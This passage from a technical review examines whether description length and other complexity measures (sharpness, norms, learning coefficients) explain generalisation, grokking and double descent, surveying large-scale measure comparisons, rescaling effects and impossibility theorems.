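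The idea that grokking and double descent share a process would be easier to defend if description length rose and fell in both. Jeffares and colleagues tracked effective parameters through both, but the description-length studies of grokking have not shown this rise and fall in double descent. DeMoss and colleagues compressed networks throughout training but used one network size per task, and Liu, Zhong and Tegmark measured the linear mapping number at only one width. Cullen and colleagues varied the width and found that local learning coefficients grew with it. This is the opposite of a fall in complexity past the peak in test error, but their networks generalised at every width, so there was no such peak. Qiu and colleagues' codes for language models got shorter at a given loss as the models grew. But those models had about 20 training tokens per weight, far more text than they could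 store at 3.6 bits per weight, so they were not in the range of Belkin and colleagues' second descent.

When some training labels are wrong, description length may not fall very far, because a network that fits the wrong labels has to store them. If random labels replace a fifth of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, storing the resulting labels takes about 62,500 bits, even for a receiver who knows the true ones. This minimum is the same for a network at the peak and for one a hundred times larger, although the larger one may have a much lower test error. There is no such minimum in grokking on clean data.

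## Large comparisons of complexity measures

Most experiments on grokking and double descent follow a few networks through training. Researchers can also test a complexity measure by training thousands of networks in different ways and checking whether those that score lower on it generalise better. The largest comparisons mostly test norms, sharpness and parameter counts, some of which amount to description lengths under a particular code.

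### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared how well more than 40 measures predicted the generalisation gap (test error minus training error) of over 10,000 convolutional networks. For their main set, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three values each of batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width, giving 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations. They repeated the experiment five times and ran it on photographs of house numbers. They stopped training at the same low training loss each time, because otherwise the loss would have helped to predict which networks generalised.

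They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of networks, the measure gets +1 if the network with the higher value also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. The score is the average over all pairs. Suppose three networks have gaps of 10, 15 and 20 points, and a measure gives them values of 1, 3 and 2. It orders two of the three pairs correctly, so it scores (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

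A measure can do well on this score by tracking a single training choice. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure ranking networks perfectly by depth and otherwise guessing would score 0.362. They therefore calculated the correlation among networks that differ in only one choice, and averaged it over all seven choices. The depth measure gets only 0.11 on this controlled score.

| Measure | Only depth changes | Only dropout changes | Controlled score | All pairs |
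|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Weight norm relative to tolerated noise | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Path norm | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Weight norm | 0.33 | −0.52 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Number of weights | −0.91 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Distance from starting weights | 0.53 | −0.83 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Spectral bound from starting weights | −0.91 | −0.85 | −0.51 | −0.58 |
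| Sharpness bound from starting weights | −0.91 | −0.84 | −0.54 | −0.23 |

The best measure depends on how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their size, before the training error reaches 10%. The less they can move, the sharper the solution. Its controlled score of 0.52 means it ordered about 76% of the pairs correctly. The worst measure ordered about 23% correctly, so reversing its ranking would have worked about as well as using the best measure. The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. The spectral bound depends on the largest singular value of each layer.

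Several of these measures can be interpreted directly in bits. If every weight can change by a tenth of its size, the sender can leave out the later digits, so the best measure roughly reflects the number of digits needed per weight, without counting the weights. The worst measure is a full bound built from the same kind of sharpness, and its scores for depth and width match those of the parameter count to three decimal places. It seems to have followed the number of weights whenever the architecture changed, but deeper networks generalised better in this experiment.

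The measure in the second row is the closest to a complete description length. If the two distributions in the variational code are normal with the same standard deviation σ, and one is centred at zero, encoding the weights takes ‖w‖²/(2σ²) nats. This measure did fairly well overall but scored −0.09 when only width changed. Jiang and colleagues' results do not include compressed file size, prequential code length, the linear mapping number or the local learning coefficient (LLC).

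### Averages and worst cases

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues against averaging a measure's error across experimental settings. Suppose measure A orders 90% of pairs correctly in each of 100 settings, while measure B orders every pair correctly in 90 settings and every pair incorrectly in the other ten. Both have an average error of 10%, but A is a noisy predictor, while any theory behind B must be wrong in the ten settings where it fails.

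"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" tested 24 measures from the earlier comparison on CIFAR-10 and Street View House Numbers (SVHN), using over 1.6 million ranking evaluations. Each setting compared two groups of networks that differed in one choice, such as having two or three layers, with ten random seeds per group. Every measure had at least one setting in which it wrongly predicted which group would generalise better for all the seeds.

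The failures depended on which property of the training setup changed. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some norm-based bounds rose with more data in small, shallow networks. One of the better measures correctly predicted the effect of going from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Width was hard to test because it hardly affected the generalisation gap. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out such noise.

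Judging a measure by its worst setting is severe, because one failure among thousands gives it the worst possible score. On the house numbers alone, some measures were fairly robust in 90% of settings. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory may have a limited scope, but want researchers to find out where it fails. This is also a concern for Yang and colleagues' prequential regret. They calculated its high correlation with the generalisation gap across all their networks together, which does not show whether the relation holds when only depth or only dropout changes.

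### Rescaling the weights

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that flatness can also change when the network's function does not. Flatness has long been linked to description length because the weights in a flat minimum can change without raising the loss much, so the sender can round them more coarsely.

Take a network with one ReLU unit, which computes w₂ × max(w₁x, 0). Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves every output the same. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is squared error.

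| | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared weight norm | 2 | 100.01 |
| Total curvature of the loss | 4 | 200.02 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Loss after raising w₂ by 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent that is arbitrarily sharp. Measuring the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't help, because that volume is infinite around every such minimum. In the example, the loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, so the region extends without end. As the last row of the table shows, a proportional change in the weights has the same effect before and after rescaling, which may explain why sharpness relative to weight size did better in Jiang and colleagues' comparison.

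The definition of each description-length measure determines how the measure responds when one multiplies all the weights and biases in a ReLU layer by a constant and divides the next layer's weights by the same constant.

| Measure | Effect of rescaling |
|---|---|
| Prequential code length | None, because the code never uses the final weights |
| Linear mapping number | None, because the outputs along each path stay the same |
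| Exact LLC | None, because volumes change by a constant factor and shrink at the same rate |
| Estimated LLC | Can change, because the pull towards the solution depends on distance |
| Effective rank of a matrix | None, unless individual neurons have different scaling factors |
| Coarse-grained compressed size | Can change, because all matrices share one rounding grid |
| Weight norm | Changes |
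| Variational code length of the weights | Changes if the reference distribution stays fixed |

The estimated LLC can differ greatly from the exact one. In the example, the exact value is 1/2 at both settings of the weights. With the strong pull that Urdshals and colleagues used for language models, the estimate would be about 0.14 before rescaling and 0.48 after.

Rescaling is a smaller problem when researchers compare networks trained in the same way, since weight decay pushes the layers' weights towards a balanced size. Flatness can still fail to predict generalisation for other reasons. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat solutions can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks, and relates the difference in sharpness to the shape of the decision boundary.

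### Small changes to training

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that even measures unaffected by rescaling can be unstable. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on different numbers of clothing images. With one optimiser, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. With another, it was near 0.1 and no longer changed steadily with the amount of data. Reducing the second optimiser's learning rate tenfold brought the path norm back above 100,000. Test error was nearly the same in all three setups.

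Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should change with the optimiser when the optimiser changes the function the network learns, but they object to large swings in the measure when predictions and test error stay nearly the same. Stability alone is not enough, because the parameter count was among the most stable measures in their tests and still ranks networks badly.

Zhang and Louis also examined compression bounds for image classifiers from 2022, which are among the tightest available. As the training set grew, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, while the complexity term stayed almost flat. The bound was therefore tight mainly because the compressed network fitted its training data poorly. They conclude that the bound may reflect the compression method more than the reason the original network generalises. The flat complexity term is a weaker objection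 to the bound, since the length of a rule should not grow with the number of examples. The term may also have stayed flat partly because each test kept the number of trained dimensions fixed.

The measure that did best in Zhang and Louis's tests is a kind of description length. It uses the probability P that a network with random weights fits all the training labels. A code that sets the length of each codeword by how often random networks produce that list of labels needs −log₂ P bits to send the actual labels. The resulting bound correctly ranked handwritten digits as easier than clothing and clothing as easier than CIFAR-10, using two-class versions of each. It also rose steadily as they corrupted more labels.

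This measure depends on the architecture and the data but not on the trained weights, so it would give the same value to a memorising and a generalising transformer trained on the same modular addition pairs. Zhang and Louis also estimate P with an approximation based on very wide networks, which leaves out the features a network learns during training.

### Limits on any measure

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that some of these failures are unavoidable. When the networks are flexible enough compared with the amount of data, no measure that uses only the training set, the trained network and the class of networks it came from can estimate test error accurately for every data source and every training algorithm.

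Suppose there are 1,000 images, each with one of two labels, and networks that can produce any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings. Someone picks the true labelling at random and reveals 500 of the labels. One algorithm happens to be biased towards the true labelling, so its test error is 0. Another picks at random among the labellings that fit the 500 known labels. It gets about half of the other 500 wrong, which is an error of 25% over all the images. In both cases, the measure receives 500 random labels and a random labelling that fits them, so its input doesn't distinguish the two algorithms. The best compromise is to predict an error of 12.5%, which is wrong by 12.5 points either way.

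This doesn't contradict the description-length bound, which is only an upper limit on test error. Almost all labellings of 1,000 images take about 1,000 bits to describe, so with 500 examples the bound is vacuous. It is valid for the lucky algorithm but very loose. It can still guarantee a low error for the few labellings with a short description.

Gastpar and colleagues then allow the measure to use a full description of the training algorithm, which covers the prequential code. This helps with some algorithms, such as one that returns the same network whatever the data. But if an algorithm learns some rules well, and training sets from those rules look like training sets from others, no measure can reliably show whether it has succeeded. In one example, the answer is a weighted sum of the input digits modulo 11, and there are fewer training examples than digits. Two different rules agree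 on only 1 in 11 inputs, so the test error is either 0 or about 91%. For algorithms biased towards a suitable subset of these rules, any estimate is wrong by at least 45 points with a probability of more than 0.4, while guessing between the two possible errors would be wrong half the time.

A measure can avoid these limits if its users state which data sources it is for, or assume enough about the training algorithm. Chatterjee and Sudijono's theorem, for example, restricts the data by assuming that a short program produced the labels. Measuring error on held-out examples also avoids the problem, but doesn't explain why a network generalises. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that a measure may not need to be accurate everywhere, and their theorems don't rule out one that ranks ordinary networks well on natural data.

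### Is a preference for simple solutions enough?

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that existing theory accounts for much of what seems strange about neural networks, including double descent, the success of very large models, and benign overfitting, where a model fits noisy labels exactly but still predicts well. His central idea is a soft inductive bias, which lets a model express almost any function but favours simpler solutions among those that fit the data.

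On this view, a network can fit random labels because it can use a complicated solution when it has to, but it can settle on a simple one when the labels follow a rule. The description-length bound formalises this because it depends on the solution's codeword, not on how many other functions the network could express. The same principle applies to other models. In the two-point regression example, the penalty on squared weights that removed most of the error peak is a soft preference for simpler solutions. However, Wilson regards some features of deep learning as relatively distinctive, including representation learning.

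One objection is that almost any method favours something one could call simple. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes this point about related work on simplicity in neural networks. Every predictor corresponds to some description-length function, so a preference for short descriptions means little until someone specifies the code. The bounds that Wilson relies on partly meet this objection, because they require choosing the code before seeing the data and give a checkable number.

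*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites Wilson's work for the view that networks are biased towards simple functions that generalise well, but leaves open how that bias arises. It suggests that the answer will depend on the details of training and the properties of natural data, rather than on generic statements. Wilson's argument can hold without that answer, because the bound applies however training found the network. But the argument cannot predict when a network will grok or whether it will memorise first.

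The bound also requires a short description, and the evidence for one varies between tasks. Lotfi, Finzi and their colleagues found descriptions of language models short enough to give useful bounds. DeMoss and colleagues compressed regularised transformers that generalise almost perfectly on modular addition, but the compressed descriptions are still far too long to give a useful bound.
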